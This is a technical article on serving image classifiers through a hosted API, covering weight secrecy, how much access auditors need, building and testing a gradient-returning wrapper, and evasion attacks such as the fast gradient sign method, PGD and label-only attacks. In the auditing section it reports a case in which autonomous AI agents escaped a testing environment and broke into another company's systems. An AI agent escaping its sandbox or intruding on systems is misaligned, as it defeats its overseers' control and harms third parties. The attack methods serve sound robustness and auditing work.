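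A classifier's weights work poorly as a secret key. Replacing a leaked cryptographic key takes seconds, but replacing leaked weights means retraining the model, and the new version may share many of the old one's weaknesses. Each reply from the classifier also reveals some information about its weights, whereas a good cipher's output reveals almost nothing about its key.

Secrecy can still make an attack harder. Oh and colleagues altered photographs slightly to fool the ImageNet classifiers, which got about three in ten unaltered photographs wrong. When the attacker had full knowledge of the target network, it got every altered photograph wrong. When the attacker knew nothing about the design and prepared the changes on networks from several families, the error rate was 82.2%. It rose to 85.7% when the attacker guessed the network's family before preparing the changes.

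Li and colleagues found that hiding the architecture had a larger effect on copying. They used an existing extraction method against a digit classifier that was 86.4% accurate. The attacker's copy reached 68.5% with the target's architecture, 45.9% with a random one, and 62.8% with one inferred from the target's replies. Hiding the architecture therefore lowered the copy's accuracy by about 23 percentage points, but inferring it recovered about 17 of them. This was a single experiment on digits, so the exact figures may not carry over to other models.

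Hiding the packaged classifier's architecture probably does less to prevent evasion than these figures suggest. The attack with full knowledge worked so well because it could use the target's own gradients, which the package returns. Knowing how a defence works may still help an attacker choose a better attack.

A benchmark organiser who sees a model only through the package can run standard gradient attacks but can't design one for a defence that the owner hasn't described. A good score then shows only that the model resisted the standard attacks, whereas Kerckhoffs's principle would require it to resist an attacker who knows how the defence works. The owner could fix this by describing the defence to the organiser under a confidentiality agreement while keeping the weights private.

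### How much access auditors need

Auditors face the same difficulty with higher stakes, and they disagree about what to do. Casper and colleagues argue that auditors who must guess which inputs matter may miss a backdoor, a hidden trigger that makes the model misbehave. They add that a developer who knows the tests can adjust the model's answers to them without fixing the underlying fault.

mathbabe's *Black box auditing is fine* (2024), a blog post by a working auditor, rejects this case point by point. The author doesn't rely on guessed inputs, because companies and regulators supply historical data showing how a system treated real people. An audit should establish whether something is going wrong, and finding the cause is a job for engineers. An auditor who was also paid to fix problems would have a conflict of interest. If a model consistently passes a good battery of discrimination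 tests, the author doesn't care how it reasons.

That reply is convincing for a hiring model with years of decisions behind it, but less so for a backdoor, since historical data won't reveal a trigger that nobody has used yet. The two sides partly have different audits in mind, and a recent experiment suggests that the access an auditor needs depends on what the audit is meant to find out.

Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026), in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, trained neural networks to audit thousands of small classifiers, each with five input values. One task was to estimate a fairness gap, the difference between a classifier's average predictions for two groups. Making the auditing networks larger and allowing them more queries reduced their average error by 0.04 to 0.10, whereas giving them access to logits and hidden layers reduced it by only 0.01 to 0.03. We would expect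 this result from mathbabe's argument, since the fairness gap is a property of the outputs.

The result reversed when the auditor had to catch a dishonest developer. The developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. The researchers scored detection on a scale where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation of honest from false answers. With labels alone, the score stayed at about 0.5 however many queries the auditor made. Logits added 0.08 on average, the last hidden layer another 0.06 and the first hidden layer 0.05.

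*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that black-box access is the minimum for an informative audit and carries fewer risks than deeper access. It also says black-box audit results are guaranteed to match how the system would behave in practice. That guarantee holds only if the developer answers auditors with the same model, and in the same way, as it answers everyone else.

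Goyal and colleagues did not test input gradients, but an auditor could use them to check whether the server's answers are consistent. If the server returns (3, −1) as the gradient of logit 1 at (1, 1), then moving to (1.01, 1) should raise that logit by about 0.03. This check may catch a developer who substitutes the answer to a different input at a few chosen points, but it will not catch one who answers every query from a second, better-behaved model, because that model's logits and gradients agree with each other.

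Owners who resist deeper access fear exposing personal information as well as trade secrets. Charnock and colleagues add that evaluators who work for several AI companies may unintentionally carry knowledge from one to another, and that a malicious evaluator could misuse a version of a model without safeguards. They consider leaks by evaluators unlikely and think that technical and legal controls can probably contain the risks. Casper and colleagues report that Google, while lobbying on the EU's AI Act in 2021, claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code. They call the claim unsubstantiated.

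A model's owner usually decides how much access outsiders get. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) notes that outside access to the most advanced systems, often limited to black-box queries, is still at the developer's discretion. Goyal and colleagues describe a case in which autonomous OpenAI agents escaped a testing environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Three researchers carried out the only outside investigation, over six days at OpenAI's offices. They could address seven questions agreed in advance but could not query the main model involved, and OpenAI could redact non-public information from their report.

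### Remote access as a middle way

Casper and colleagues propose giving auditors deeper access through an API in an attempt to satisfy both sides. Charnock and colleagues include such access in the deepest of the three levels they propose for evaluators, and describe that level as more innovative than current best practice. They also discuss secure enclaves, protected areas of a processor that keep data hidden while computing on it, and zero-knowledge proofs, which let an owner prove a fact about a model without revealing the model. They think both need to become more efficient before auditors can rely on them for large models.

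Researchers can already study a model's internals remotely. *NNsight and NDIF* (2024) describes a programming library and a server for studying very large language models. A researcher writes an experiment that reads or changes values inside the model, and the library turns the experiment into a list of operations, which it sends to the server to run. The researcher can inspect the inputs, outputs and gradients of every component, even in a model with 405 billion parameters, which is too large for most laboratories to run.

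The models on that server are open-weight, so anyone can download their parameters. The system shows that studying internals remotely is practical, but it doesn't show that remote access can keep weights secret. Unrestricted access to internals would protect very little. If the owner of the example network let an auditor read the hidden values before ReLU, the input (1, 0) would return (2, −1) and the input (0, 1) would return (1, 2). Those are the two columns of A, so two queries would reveal half the network's weights. To keep the weights secret, an owner would have to restrict auditors to approved analyses and return only summaries, which limits what the auditors can explore.

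The package avoids that leak by returning no activations, but its auditors then cannot run tests that use them. Goyal and colleagues measured how much activations help with one such test, detecting lies by language models. Access to the hidden layer closest to the output raised the detection score by 0.13 on average, and each further layer added 0.01 or less. However, even with full access and the most data, the score averaged only 0.67 on other types of lie, compared with 0.99 on the type used in training.

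An auditor cannot answer every question by collecting more gradients. The service's replies don't include the training data or the developer's internal test results. If the service filters inputs before they reach the classifier, the auditor may be unable to tell whether the model or the filter prevented a failure. The owner can also replace the model halfway through an audit or withdraw it afterwards, which would stop anyone from repeating the tests.

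Hosting gives the owner another advantage over the auditor, because the log that helps catch attackers also records every audit query. The owner could study that log and adjust the model's answers to similar tests, passing the next audit without fixing the model. To guard against this, the auditor could withhold some test inputs until the owner commits to a fixed version of the model, for instance by publishing a cryptographic hash of the weight file. The hash would reveal nothing useful about the weights, but the auditor would still need a trusted inspector or a cryptographic proof to confirm that the server was using that file.

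## Building and testing the wrapper

The wrapper is the code between the callers and the network. It checks each request, runs the network and returns the outputs that the caller's access level allows. Most of this is ordinary server programming, but it is easy to miss a bug that returns wrong gradients without raising an error or exposes the weights along with the outputs. The owner should settle the inputs first, then write the methods that compute replies, separate the model from its callers, and test the finished service from outside.

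### Settling the inputs

The range of allowed input values and the number of classes must stay fixed. Attack software needs the range because an altered image with a pixel value of 300 is invalid if the maximum is 255. Callers need the number of classes to construct v for a backward call. The software for Bethge Lab's *NIPS Adversarial Vision Challenge*, a 2018 competition between image classifiers and attacks, required every model to accept values from 0 to 255. If an entrant's network expected values from 0 to 1, the wrapper could divide the input by 255.

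The wrapper should do that division and any other preprocessing itself, so that callers can send ordinary images. It must then carry the gradient back through the same steps, so if it divides the pixels by s, it must also divide the gradient by s. The preprocessing function in Perceptron Robustness Benchmark, a library for testing models, returns the normalised image and a second function that divides a gradient by s.

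Suppose callers of the example network upload values from 0 to 255 and the wrapper divides them by 127.5. The upload (127.5, 127.5) becomes (1, 1), and the gradient of logit 1 with respect to the upload is (3, −1)/127.5, or about (0.0235, −0.0078). A wrapper that didn't divide the gradient by 127.5 would return (3, −1), which has the right direction but is 127.5 times too long. Some attacks use only the sign of each entry, so people running them wouldn't notice the error. If the divisor differs between colour channels, omitting it from the gradient also makes the direction wrong.

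Channel order causes a similar error. Some networks take the color channels in the order red, green, blue, while others take them in reverse. A wrapper that reverses the channels of the input must also reverse the channels of the gradient it returns, or callers will get the gradient for red where they expect the one for blue.

Callers should be able to send arrays of decimal numbers, not only image files. Common image formats store pixel values as whole numbers, so rounding would erase a change of 0.01 before it reached the network.

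Some preprocessing steps have no useful derivative. If the wrapper rounds each input of the example network to one decimal place, moving from (1, 1) to (1.01, 1) doesn't change the output, and the true gradient is zero almost everywhere. Returning zeros would mask the gradient. The toolbox that Nicolae and colleagues describe computes gradients backwards through a preprocessing defence and approximates them if the defence isn't differentiable. A simple approximation is to ignore the rounding and return (3, −1). This is accurate over larger steps, since raising x₁ from 0.9 to 1.1 raises logit 1 from 1.7 to 2.3, a slope of 3. The specification has to state which kind of gradient the service returns so that a benchmark organiser can interpret the result.

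### Writing the methods

One forward method and one backward method can supply all the access levels:

```
load the network, freeze its weights, set evaluation mode

forward(x):
    check the shape, number type and range of x
    z = network(preprocess(x))
    return z as a plain array

backward(x, v):
    check x as before; check that v holds K finite numbers
    z = network(preprocess(x))
    s = v[1]*z[1] + ... + v[K]*z[K]
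    return the gradient of s with respect to x, as a plain array

lossgrad(x, y):
    v = softmax(forward(x))
    v[y] = -(sum of the other entries of v)
    return backward(x, v)
```

The backward method works because the gradient of s is Jᵀv, which the software can compute in one pass without building J. The method takes x again and repeats the forward computation, so the server doesn't have to store earlier requests. Repeating the computation takes extra time but avoids mixing up two callers' inputs.

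The second line of lossgrad sums the other probabilities instead of subtracting 1 from the probability of class y, which avoids rounding error in loss gradients for very confident predictions.

Evaluation mode matters because, in training mode, dropout switches off random units and batch normalisation makes the output for one image depend on the others in its batch. Recurrent networks, which process sequences, are an exception. According to the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox documentation, computing their gradients in evaluation mode raises an error when PyTorch uses Nvidia's cuDNN software. The toolbox therefore puts these models in training mode and freezes only the dropout and batch-normalisation layers.

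### Two existing interfaces

Foolbox and the Adversarial Robustness Toolbox already define methods for these tasks. Using the same names and array shapes saves callers some work.

| What the caller wants | Foolbox 2 | Adversarial Robustness Toolbox |
|---|---|---|
| Logits | forward(inputs) | predict(x), if the model outputs logits |
| Loss gradient | gradient(inputs, labels) | loss_gradient(x, y) |
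| Logits and loss gradient | forward_and_gradient(inputs, labels) | predict and loss_gradient |
| Row k of the Jacobian | backward(gradient, inputs), with a one-hot vector as the first argument | class_gradient(x, label=k) |
| Jᵀv for any v | backward(gradient, inputs), with v as the first argument | A weighted sum of the rows from class_gradient(x) |

Methods with similar names don't always compute the same thing. Foolbox 2 always uses cross-entropy as its loss, whereas the toolbox differentiates whichever loss the developer supplied when wrapping the model. In version 1.0.0, the toolbox's class_gradient let the caller choose between gradients of logits and gradients of probabilities. The current method differentiates whatever the model outputs, so a model that ends in softmax gives gradients of probabilities. For class 1 of the example network at (1, 1), the result is about (0.316, −0.181)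 instead of the logit gradient, (3, −1).

Neither interface guarantees that the gradients are right. According to the Foolbox 2 documentation, callers can rely only on being able to call these methods, and "the gradient can be wrong". This allows legitimate uses such as the composite model that Rauber and colleagues describe, which combines one network's predictions with another's gradients so that gradient attacks can run against a classifier that has no gradients of its own. Foolbox also has a wrapper that replaces true gradients with estimates from random samples. A caller who sees only the method names can't tell either one from a model that returns its own gradients.

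Foolbox 3 is a complete rewrite that changes how a remote model can be connected. Version 2 exchanged NumPy arrays. Version 3 uses a layer described in *EagerPy* (2020), which lets the same code work natively with PyTorch, TensorFlow, JAX and NumPy. The Foolbox 3 reference for its model classes lists a method for changing the input range but no gradient or backward method. Attacks get their gradients by having the framework differentiate the model directly, which fails for a remote service because the framework can't trace calculations that run on another server.

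A caller can work around this with a short PyTorch adapter. The adapter's forward function sends x to the server and returns the logits. Its backward function receives the gradient of the attack's loss with respect to the logits, sends it to the server as v, and returns the server's reply. PyTorch can then treat the remote classifier as one differentiable step in a longer calculation. If the owner offers only loss gradients, the adapter works only for losses that depend on the differences between logits.

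### Keeping the model out of the caller's hands

These libraries serve developers who test their own models, and they don't hide anything. Adversarial Robustness Toolbox's *art.estimators* describes a property that returns the wrapped neural network itself, another that lists its hidden layers, and a method that returns the output of any layer. If the wrapper runs in the caller's process, the caller can retrieve the network directly. Renaming or deleting these methods doesn't help much, because Python has no truly private attributes and the wrapper must hold the network to run it.

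A PyTorch tensor is an array that may carry a record of the operations that produced it, which PyTorch uses to compute gradients. If the wrapper returns logits with this record attached, a caller in the same process can follow it back through the layers to the weights. Freezing the weights doesn't prevent this, because the record still stores the values needed to compute the input gradient, and these include weights. The wrapper should detach each result from the record and copy it into a plain array. Input gradients come without such a record unless the developer has set PyTorch to keep one so that they can be differentiated again.

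Even if the wrapper returns only plain arrays, the model has to run somewhere the caller can't inspect. A separate process on the caller's computer gives little protection, because an administrator can read its memory and files. Anyone who receives a container, which bundles a program with everything it needs to run, can unpack it and copy the weight file. Deleting the file in a later build step may leave it in an earlier layer of the container image. If the owner encrypts the file, they have to protect the key instead, because the program needs it to run the model. The owner therefore has to keep the container on a machine that callers don't control and let them reach it only over a network.

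The server should accept and return simple data, such as lists of numbers in a documented binary format. It should reject Python's pickle format, because loading a pickle can run code chosen by the sender, and that code could read the weights.

### Two benchmarks that served models over HTTP

Rauber and Brendel's *Robust Vision Benchmark* describes an early package of this kind, first released in August 2017. A team submitted a script, the network's weights and a Dockerfile, which specifies how to build a container. The script loaded the network, wrapped it as a Foolbox model and started an HTTP server to answer requests. Other teams submitted attacks in the same form. The package also included a program for testing a submission locally before uploading it.

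The 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge, run by some of the same people, returned only labels. The organizers considered this more realistic than providing the scores and gradients available in the earlier benchmark. Brendel and colleagues pointed out that deployed systems such as autonomous cars don't give attackers gradients or confidence values. They added that masked gradients or added noise could easily defeat most existing attacks, even when internal information was available, and they wanted to encourage attacks that didn't need that information.

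The organisers planned to run models and attacks in an isolated environment where each attack could communicate with only one model, through a very limited HTTP interface. The rules in AIcrowd's *NIPS 2018 : Adversarial Vision Challenge (Robust Model Track)* required classifiers to be deterministic (always giving the same answer to the same input) and stateless (keeping no memory of earlier inputs). Brendel and colleagues explain that a classifier with a memory could store the original images and recognise altered versions later. The organisers counted a failure to answer a legitimate input as a successful attack, so a team couldn't improve its score by refusing difficult images.

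Each attack in the competition could make up to 1,000 queries per sample image, but that limit would restrict attackers much less if the server returned gradients. The images were in colour, with 64 × 64 pixels (12,288 values) each, and belonged to 200 classes. Even with access to logits, an attacker would need 12,289 queries to measure the Jacobian by finite differences. With backward calls, an attacker would need only 200, one per class, so 1,000 queries would be enough for five Jacobians. The owner of a server that returns gradients therefore can't simply copy a query limit from a service that returns only labels.

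Isolating the models from the attacks did more to keep the competition fair than to keep the models secret. Teams gave their weights to the organisers and had to publish their code to qualify for the final scoring. An owner who wants secrecy can use the same separation, but has to run the server themselves or trust whoever does.

### Leaks through errors, timing and image size

A server that never sends the weight file can still reveal the network's structure through its error messages. If a caller sends three values to the example network instead of two, PyTorch's error message may include the shapes of the two matrices it couldn't multiply, 1 × 3 and 2 × 2. The second shape gives the size of the first layer. A full error report may also include file names, layer names and lines of source code. The wrapper should check every request before it reaches the network, return the same short message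 for any failure, and write the details only to the owner's log.

Response times also reveal information. Deeper networks usually take longer, and some designs stop early on easy inputs, so a caller may be able to tell which path an image took. If the server stores recent answers, an unusually quick reply may reveal that somebody else has already sent the same image. Random delays offer only weak protection because a caller can average them out. If delays vary by about 10 milliseconds, the average of 10,000 replies varies by only about 0.1 milliseconds. Sending every reply after the same fixed time hides more but makes all callers wait as long as the slowest case takes.

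The required image size can also be a clue to the network's architecture. Rauber and Brendel told teams that it was usually 224 for networks like VGG and 299 for networks like Inception. The owner can accept a different size and resize images inside the wrapper, but the gradients may reveal this. If the wrapper accepts 256 × 256 images and crops them to the central 224 × 224, the outer 16 pixels on every side will always have a gradient of exactly zero, so a caller can work out the crop from a few replies. Because these gradients are correct, the owner can't remove the leak without changing the preprocessing or returning less accurate answers.

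### Testing the gradients

The basic test compares a gradient from the server with slopes measured through the forward method. Each slope is a central difference, which moves one input value up and down by a small step h and divides the change in the logit by 2h. For the example network at (1, 1) with h = 0.01, changing x₁ gives class 1 logits of 2.03 and 1.97, so the slope is 0.06/0.02 = 3. Changing x₂ gives class 1 logits of 1.99 and 2.01, so the slope is −1. A backward call with v = (1, 0) must therefore return (3, −1).

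Several common faults give numbers that look reasonable, so the tester needs to know the exact answer in advance. These values are for the example network without any scaling of the inputs:

| Test | Correct reply | Reply with a typical fault |
|---|---|---|
| Backward call at (1, 1), v = (1, 0) | (3, −1) | (0.316, −0.181) if the wrapper applies softmax first |
| The same call with reversed inputs and a wrapper that restores their order | (−1, 3) | (3, −1) if the wrapper doesn't reverse the gradient |
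| The first call repeated | (3, −1) both times | (6, −2) the second time if the wrapper adds new gradients to old ones |
| Backward call at (1, 1), v = (1, 1) | (−1, 2) | (3, −1) if the wrapper uses only the first entry of v |
| Loss gradient for label 1, two copies of (1, 1) in a batch | (−0.332, 0.190) for each | (−0.166, 0.095) for each if the wrapper averages the loss over the batch |
| Backward call for (1, 1) and (1, 0.4) in a batch, v = (1, 0) for each | (3, −1) and (2, 1) | (5, 0) if the wrapper adds the two gradients together |

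The batch-averaging fault is especially easy to introduce because PyTorch averages cross-entropy over a batch by default. Testing one image at a time would never reveal the fault.

A correct wrapper can also fail the central-difference test at a point where a ReLU switches on or off. At (1, 0.5), the second hidden unit of the example network computes −1 + 2·0.5 = 0. Raising x₂ to 0.51 turns the unit on and gives 2.51 − 0.02 = 2.49 for logit 1. Lowering x₂ to 0.49 leaves the unit off and also gives 2.49. The central difference is therefore 0, but a backward call returns 1 if the software sets ReLU's derivative at zero to 0, and −1 if it sets that derivative to 1. The logit has no single correct slope at this point, because its slope is 1 when x₂ is just below 0.5 and −1 when it is just above.

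The tester can detect such points by measuring the slope separately on each side. At (1, 0.5), the slopes are 1 below and −1 above, so the tester should discard the point. At (1, 1), both are −1. In a large network, a random image will rarely lie exactly on a switch, but a step may cross one. A smaller step makes this less likely.

Steps can also be too small for single-precision arithmetic. With h = 0.000001, the two values of logit 1 should differ by only 0.000006, and rounding may change that difference by several per cent. With h = 0.001, the difference is 0.006 and rounding hardly matters. The owner can run the model in double precision for a stricter test before release. Each pixel tested must also be at least h from both ends of its range, since adding h to a pixel at 255 would take it out of range.

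Checking every entry this way would take 301,056 forward calls for a 224 × 224 colour image. A faster test moves all the pixels at once in a random direction r and compares the measured slope with the dot product of the gradient and r. It takes two forward calls and one backward call. In the example, the gradient is (3, −1), so for r = (0.6, 0.8) the predicted slope is 3·0.6 − 0.8 = 1. The measured logits are 2.01 and 1.99, which also give a slope of 1. If the wrapper had swapped the gradient's entries, the predicted slope would have been 1.8. Testing a single direction can miss an error, so the tester should try several on each image.

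If the wrapper approximates the gradient of a rounding step, it should fail this test for small h. The tester then has to check the gradient against the approximation in the specification and use the forward method only for steps large enough to change the rounded value.

These tests show that the forward and backward methods agree with each other, but both could be wrong in the same way. The owner should therefore compare the service's logits with those of the original network on the same images. Foolbox's troubleshooting advice lists mismatched preprocessing as one reason they may differ. According to the same advice, a model that seems deterministic can occasionally change its answer near a decision boundary, because the software may add floating-point numbers in a different order each time. Small differences in logits are acceptable if the specification gives a tolerance, but they can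 still change the label when two logits are almost equal. Evasion attacks often end near decision boundaries, so a benchmark organiser should check successful attacks more than once.

The tester should send the same inputs alone, in batches and in a different order to check whether the outputs depend on earlier requests. Brendel and colleagues planned a similar test of whether models' decisions depended on past inputs. The tester should also send inputs with the wrong shape, missing values and numbers outside the allowed range, and confirm that every error message is the same.

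The owner should repeat the tests after every change to the model, the preprocessing or the server's software, and include a version number in each reply. Rauber and colleagues number Foolbox releases so that users can tell which updates may affect benchmark results, and advise reporting the version with every result. The version number matters even more for a classifier behind a server, because callers can't otherwise tell whether a different answer comes from a new model or a fault in the wrapper.

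## Fooling the classifier through its gradients

A wrapper that passes these tests returns correct gradients to every caller allowed to request them, including attackers. Most evasion attacks that researchers call "white-box" need little more than these gradients.

### One large step

Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy introduced the fast gradient sign method in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014). The attacker requests the loss gradient for the current label y, keeps only the sign of each entry, and moves every input value by the same amount ε:

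x′ = x + ε sign(∇ₓL(x, y))

For the example network at (1, 1), the loss gradient for label 1 is about (−0.332, 0.190). Its signs are (−1, +1), so the attacker moves to (1 − ε, 1 + ε). The hidden values become 3 − ε and 1 + 3ε, and the logits become 2 − 4ε and −1 + 7ε. The margin, the first logit minus the second, is 3 − 11ε. At ε = 0.3 the logits are (0.8, 1.1) and the label changes to 2. The attacker made one gradient query and didn't need to know that the network has hidden units.

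The 11 is the sum of 7 and 4, the sizes of the margin's two slopes. If the attacker had lowered both inputs by ε, the two effects would have partly cancelled and the margin would have fallen by only 3ε. With the sign step, every input moves the margin in the same direction, so the total effect grows with the number of inputs. In a 224 × 224 colour image, if the slopes averaged 0.001 in size, changing each of the 150,528 values by 0.01 would move the margin by about 1.5. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that this is why tiny changes fool large networks. Designers choose components such as ReLU because they behave almost linearly and are easy to train, but in a nearly linear function of many inputs, small changes can add up to a large change in the output.

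When the method's designers tested it, a step of 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1 made one digit classifier misread 89.4% of the altered images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. A step of 0.1 fooled a classifier of small colour photographs 87.15% of the time. *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) points out that the method was designed for speed rather than to find the smallest change that works. To get a particular wrong label, an attacker computes the loss gradient for that label and steps in the opposite direction.

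### Many small steps

A gradient describes the network only near the point where the server measured it. Projected gradient descent (PGD) therefore takes small steps of size α and requests a new gradient after each one:

xₜ₊₁ = Proj(xₜ + α sign(∇ₓL(xₜ, y)))

Proj moves any value more than ε from the original back to that limit. The attacker does this on their own computer, so each step requires one loss-gradient call. *Adversarial Robustness of Vision in Open Foundation Models* (2025) describes PGD as the standard benchmark attack for evaluating defences.

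With α = 0.1 and ε = 0.3, the attack moves (1, 1) to (0.9, 1.1), (0.8, 1.2) and then (0.7, 1.3), and the margin falls from 3 to 1.9, 0.8 and then −0.3. A fourth step would reach (0.6, 1.4), and Proj would return it to (0.7, 1.3). Small steps gain nothing over one step of size ε here because no hidden unit switches on or off along the way.

Because hidden units switch on and off, the attack's result can depend on where it starts. At (1, 0.4) the second hidden unit is off and the margin's slopes are (4, 2), so the attack lowers both inputs. With ε = 0.5 it ends at (0.5, −0.1), where the margin is still 1.8. But the network misclassifies the opposite corner of the allowed square, (0.5, 0.9), where the logits are (0.6, 0.7). PGD reaches that corner only if it starts in the 40% of the square where the second unit is on. Attackers therefore usually repeat the attack from several random points.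 Ten random starts would all fail here only about 0.6% of the time.

Other attacks search for the smallest change that fools the classifier. DeepFool treats the classifier as linear, calculates the distance to the nearest class boundary, steps there and repeats. At (1, 1) the distance is 3/√(7² + 4²), or about 0.372. The Carlini–Wagner attack maximises a loss minus a penalty on the size of the change, and repeats the search with different penalties. Backward calls supply both the differences between rows of the Jacobian, which DeepFool needs, and the gradient of a loss that the attacker designs, which the Carlini–Wagner attack needs.

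*AttackBench* (Cinà, Rony and colleagues, 2024) tested 102 implementations of 20 gradient attacks by wrapping each target model in an object that counted forward and backward passes, which required no changes to the attacks' code. The package offers the same two operations, so the PyTorch adapter described earlier could probably connect most of these attacks to the server.

### Attacks without gradients

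A caller who receives scores can estimate the gradient from random directions, as Truong and colleagues did. Ilyas and colleagues take a small step σ both ways along each of n directions uᵢ and compute

g = (1/2nσ) Σᵢ [F(x + σuᵢ) − F(x − σuᵢ)] uᵢ

where F is the score they want to change. They then run PGD with the signs of g. In the example network, let F be the margin and let the directions be (1, 1) and (1, −1). The measured slopes are 3 and 11, and the average of 3·(1, 1) and 11·(1, −1) is (7, −4), the exact gradient of the margin. This took four queries. For a photograph, a practical number of directions gives a much rougher answer.

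Some attackers don't use the gradient. They make random changes and keep each one only if it lowers the margin. *Dashed Line Defense* (2026) counts such an attack as successful when the margin is negative. The best-known version, Square Attack, changes square patches of the image. *Random Logit Scaling* (2026) reports that it has a high success rate after only a few dozen queries.

If the server returns only the top few scores, the attacker's target class may not be among them. Ilyas and colleagues solve this by starting from a photograph of that class. They gradually blend in the image they want to disguise, adjusting the result to keep the target class on the list.

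An attacker who sees only labels can still measure progress before the label changes. As Ilyas and colleagues explain, the closer an image is to fooling the classifier, the more of its noisy copies will fool it. If the attacker adds random noise of up to 0.5 to each input, about 11% of the copies get label 2 at (1, 1), and about 23% do at (0.9, 1.1). The network gives both points label 1, but the attacker can tell from these shares that the second point is closer to the boundary. The attacker can then estimate the gradient of the share as if it were a score, although each measurement takes many queries.

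*Decision-Based Adversarial Attacks* (Brendel, Rauber and Bethge, 2017) introduces the Boundary Attack, which starts from an image that the classifier already gets wrong, possibly pure noise, and gradually makes it look like the original image. The attack repeatedly takes a random sideways step, then a small step towards the original, and keeps the result only if the label is still wrong. If far fewer than half of the sideways steps keep the wrong label, the attack shortens them.

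Newer label-only attacks need far fewer queries. In *Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) choose a better starting direction, then flip the signs of groups of pixels and keep the flips that bring the boundary closer. They cite earlier evidence that an attack can succeed more than 70% of the time when it has the right signs for only the 20–30% of inputs with the largest gradients.

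*Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters* (2025) claims a 100% success rate for its score-based attack on ImageNet photographs with at most 3,500 queries, while the experiments on competing attacks allowed 10,000. However, the attack's largest changes to a pixel slightly exceeded the limit set for the competing attacks.

| What the server returns | Attack | Attacker's goal | Queries per image | Success rate | Source |
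|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients | DeepFool | Any wrong label, smallest change | 7 forward and 37 backward on average | No limit on the change | Brendel and colleagues, 2017 |
| Gradients | Carlini–Wagner | Any wrong label, smallest change | 16,000 forward and 16,000 backward on average | No limit on the change | Brendel and colleagues, 2017 |
| All scores | Gradient estimation | A chosen wrong label | 11,550 (median) | 99.2% | Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 |
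| Scores | Reinforcement learning | A wrong label | At most 3,500 | 100% | *Reinforcement Learning Platform for Adversarial Black-box Attacks with Custom Distortion Filters*, 2025 |
| Top score only | Blending from the wanted class | A chosen wrong label | 49,624 (median) | 93.6% | Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 |
| Label | Share of noisy copies | A chosen wrong label | 2.7 million (median) | 90% | Ilyas and colleagues, 2018 |
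| Label | Boundary Attack | Any wrong label, smallest change | 1.2 million forward on average | No limit on the change | Brendel and colleagues, 2017 |
| Label | Sign flipping | Any wrong label | At most 1,000; median 36 when successful | 97.5% | Liu and colleagues, 2026 |

The rows aren't directly comparable, because forcing a chosen label is harder than causing any mistake, and finding the smallest possible change takes much longer than finding one that people won't notice. The three 2017 rows are the fairest to compare because they come from the same network, ResNet-50, under the same conditions. The Boundary Attack used about 27,000 times as many passes as DeepFool, and its changes were about a third larger in squared size.

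Liu and colleagues' 2026 result suggests that attackers who accept any wrong label no longer need the thousands of queries that *Random Logit Scaling* says label-only attacks require. Within 100 queries, they fooled ResNet-50 on 66% of images, changing no pixel by more than 5% of its range. They also fooled four commercial image-labelling services, including Google Cloud Vision, on 75% to 100% of images with about 20 queries each. An owner who returns only labels can therefore no longer count on attacks needing too many queries to be practical.

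Gradients still make attacks cheaper. Ilyas and colleagues quote a 2018 price of $2.40 per thousand queries for one commercial service. At that price, 2.7 million queries would cost about $6,500, while DeepFool's 44 passes would cost about ten cents. An attacker with any kind of query access may also train a surrogate model and use it to prepare the altered image.

### When gradients mislead

Gradient attacks can fail on a network that is easy to fool. Suppose the owner of the example network multiplies its logits by 1,000. At (1, 1) they become (2,000, −1,000). No label changes anywhere, so (0.7, 1.3) still fools the network. But the probability of class 2 is now about 10⁻¹³⁰³, which the computer rounds to zero because it is too small to store. Every entry of p − e₁ is then zero, and so is the loss gradient for label 1. The fast gradient sign method then has no direction in which to move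 the input, and an evaluator who tried nothing else would record that the network was never fooled.

As in the earlier rounding example, a backward call with v = (−1, 1) avoids the problem. It returns (−7,000, 4,000), whose signs are (−1, +1), so the sign step works again. A caller limited to loss gradients can take the same step by requesting the gradient for label 2, which is (7,000, −4,000), and stepping against its signs.

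Something similar happened with defensive distillation, a method that divides a network's logits by a constant during training and removes the division in use. The logits then grow by that factor, and the loss gradients vanish. Brendel and colleagues recount in their 2017 paper that the success rate of gradient attacks fell from nearly 100% to 0.5%, then recovered to almost 100% when attackers used the logits. The Boundary Attack, which ignores gradients, also fooled the distilled networks. The changes it made to images of digits were about as small as for an ordinary network, but on small colour photographs their squared size more than doubled. Brendel and colleagues conclude that distillation adds no significant robustness, which the digit result supports better than the photograph result.

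*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can mask gradients. It may include a step with no useful derivative, or whose derivative the computer can't calculate accurately. It may add randomness, so each gradient describes a slightly different network. Or it may repeat a calculation so many times that the gradient shrinks to nearly zero or becomes extremely large.

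They also list warning signs, all of which a caller of the package could check:

- One large step works better than many small ones.
- Attacks that use only scores or labels work better than attacks that use gradients.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change still fails on some inputs.
- Random sampling finds inputs that fool the classifier where gradient attacks find none.
- Allowing larger changes does not raise the success rate.

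The scaled network would fail the sampling check. About one in 224 random points within 0.3 of (1, 1) gets label 2, so the 100,000 samples that Athalye and colleagues suggest would include more than 400 such points. A high-dimensional classifier may pass the same check even if it is vulnerable, because a random change rarely lines up with the gradient. Popovic, Paudel and colleagues (2022) warn in *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* that researchers had started to treat the five signs as a sufficient test. Some defences mask gradients without showing these signs.

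### What knowledge of the structure adds

An attacker who knows why a gradient is misleading can often repair it. For a step with no useful derivative, Athalye and colleagues run the real classifier forwards but replace that step with a smooth approximation when computing the gradient backwards. If the step's output is close to its input, as with the wrapper's rounding, the simplest approximation is to ignore the step. Using the approximation in the forward pass too was many times less effective against one defence and useless against another.

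A caller of the package cannot make this repair, because the backward pass runs on the owner's server. If the wrapper rounds inputs to one decimal place and returns the true gradient, which is zero, the caller has to use scores or labels instead. A caller who knows about the rounding could still measure slopes over steps of 0.1 or more and avoid wasting queries on smaller ones.

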